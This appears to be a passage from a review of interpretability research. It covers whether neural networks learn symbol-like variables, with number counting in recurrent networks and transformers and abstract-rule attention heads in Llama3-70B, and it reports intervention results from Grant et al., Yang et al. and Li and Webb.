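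The simplification step shows how much a recovered program can depend on relabelling. Without this step, MIPS turned a network that added up the last five numbers into a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program passed each number along a chain of five variables and added them. Someone comparing the programs from two seeds would therefore have to simplify both networks in the same way first. MIPS trains five seeds of each design but needs only one that works. The benchmark counts one solution per task, so it doesn't show whether other seeds would have yielded the same program.

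These programs are symbolic in that they use discrete variables and rules. They should be closer to the network's mechanism than a smallest automaton is, because their variables come from the arrangement of the hidden states. But a program counted as a success if it gave the right outputs, which does not show that the network uses those variables.

### Number variables and interventions

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used interventions to test for number variables in neural networks. The networks received 1 to 20 items, followed by a signal, and had to produce the same number of responses and then stop. They received no number words or labels. Grant and colleagues trained networks from five random seeds for each combination of architecture and task, and excluded the few that didn't learn well enough.

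They compared three programs. The up-down program adds 1 to a single count for each item, subtracts 1 for each response, and stops at zero. The up-up program counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The third program recomputes its total from the whole sequence at every step instead of keeping a running count. It gives each item a value of 1 and each response −1, and adds them up.

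In one swap, a network has received one item and given one response, so it should stop. Replacing its count with the count from a run in which it has just received three items should make it give three more responses. To find where the network's state encodes the count, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, first with rotations only and then with any reversible linear map. The table shows how often swaps had the effect each program predicts in two kinds of gated recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. For the up-up program, the swapped variable is the count of items.

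| Network and symbols | Up-down, rotation | Up-up, rotation | Up-down, linear map | Up-up, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different symbols for items and responses | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| LSTM, different symbols | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| GRU, same symbol for both | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM, same symbol | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |

When items and responses had different symbols, the up-down program clearly fitted better under rotation. When they shared one symbol, neither program fitted the GRUs well under rotation. In one of these GRUs, the state moved along a line while the items arrived, then jumped back to the start of a parallel line. It moved along the second line in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of items, so its position was more like a measure of progress than a count.

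With linear maps, both programs fitted all the networks, partly because the up-down count equals the difference between the two up-up counts, and a linear map can define one variable in terms of others. But a program based on the progress bar reached only 72% in one GRU and 89% in another, even with linear maps. Michaud and colleagues found that networks usually store several whole numbers along directions that are not perpendicular, which is a reason to allow linear maps, since rotations can't separate such directions. Even here, a strict test can miss variables and a loose one can fit rival programs, as Sutter and colleagues found.

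The counts were also graded, in that swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "symbol-like". People too find larger numbers harder to compare, but the networks' difficulty with large numbers could come from training, because every long sequence passes through the small numbers first. The counts were also spread over many units. In a small LSTM, two of the 20 units rose and fell with the count, but swapping just those two had the predicted effect only 40% of the time.

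Two-layer transformers used a different method. The up-down count scored only 11% to 13%. Replacing the latest hidden state after the first layer with one from another sequence left the behaviour unchanged in 96% of cases, so that state can't have been carrying the count. The program that adds up the whole sequence at each step fitted much better, scoring 80% in transformers with a common way of encoding position, and 94% when blank symbols stopped them from using position as a shortcut. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs one attention layer for every step of a running count, so two layers aren't enough to count to 20 this way.

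This is an example of the problem with smallest automata in trained networks. With at most 20 items, the task has a single smallest automaton, with states for the number of responses remaining. Recurrent networks and transformers that perform the task perfectly both match this automaton, but only the recurrent networks keep a running count.

### Abstract rules in language models

The number task has a fixed set of symbols, but people can also apply a rule to things they have never seen combined before. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this ability in Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an incomplete third. For example, after "cup tree cup" and "moon fish moon", "door lamp" should continue with "door". This pattern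 is ABA, and other prompts used ABB. The model was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that together seem to carry out the task:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the earlier ones. At the second "cup", they record that this word matches the first one, and so has the role A.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look at the ends of both examples and predict that the next word will have the role A.
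3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with the role A in the third example, which is "door".

The main evidence came from pairs of prompts such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", which has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. Copying a head's output from one prompt to the other can therefore transfer the role without changing the word. For the first two groups of heads, this pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Removing the most important heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers had little effect until almost all were gone.

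The outputs of the first two groups were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also retained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

They take the results as partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the model seems to have developed its own symbols. The procedure works with arbitrary words, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for P&Q works with any P and Q. But the task has only two rules and three positions, and it does not require building larger expressions out of smaller ones. The evidence is therefore much stronger for variables than for a full classical system.

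An analysis of one model can't show whether another training run would develop the same three stages. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller transformers from scratch on a similar task, with three seeds per condition. Taylor Webb worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. The new transformers also developed symbol abstraction heads, which carry out the first stage, but not the other two groups of heads. They stored the two words of the incomplete example in separate parts of the state space, and a rule-dependent rotation moved the correct word into the part that determines the output.

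To measure that stage, Li and Webb averaged the activation vectors at the last word of the complete example, once over many ABA prompts and once over many ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average and added the other at every layer. If the network represents the role separately from the word, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give.

Whether the answer switched depended strongly on the training data. With a vocabulary of 50 words, answers never switched, and with 100 words they switched 5% of the time, although these networks handled new examples well. With 500 words or more, nearly all answers switched. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to appearing only as A and others only as B. When every word was restricted this way, the networks still did almost perfectly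 on similar prompts, but their answers hardly ever switched. With a small vocabulary, such networks also failed when the words exchanged roles. For the smallest vocabularies, switching eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the networks had learned the task.

Architecture made little difference to this measure. When Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might help with symbolic processing, the switching rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. They report the same signs in plain feed-forward networks. These results are compatible with the large difference that Grant and colleagues found between recurrent networks and transformers, because the two tests measure different things. Li and Webb tested whether a network represents the role in a form that doesn't depend on the word. Networks can share that variable and still use it differently, as the small transformers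 and Llama3-70B apparently do.
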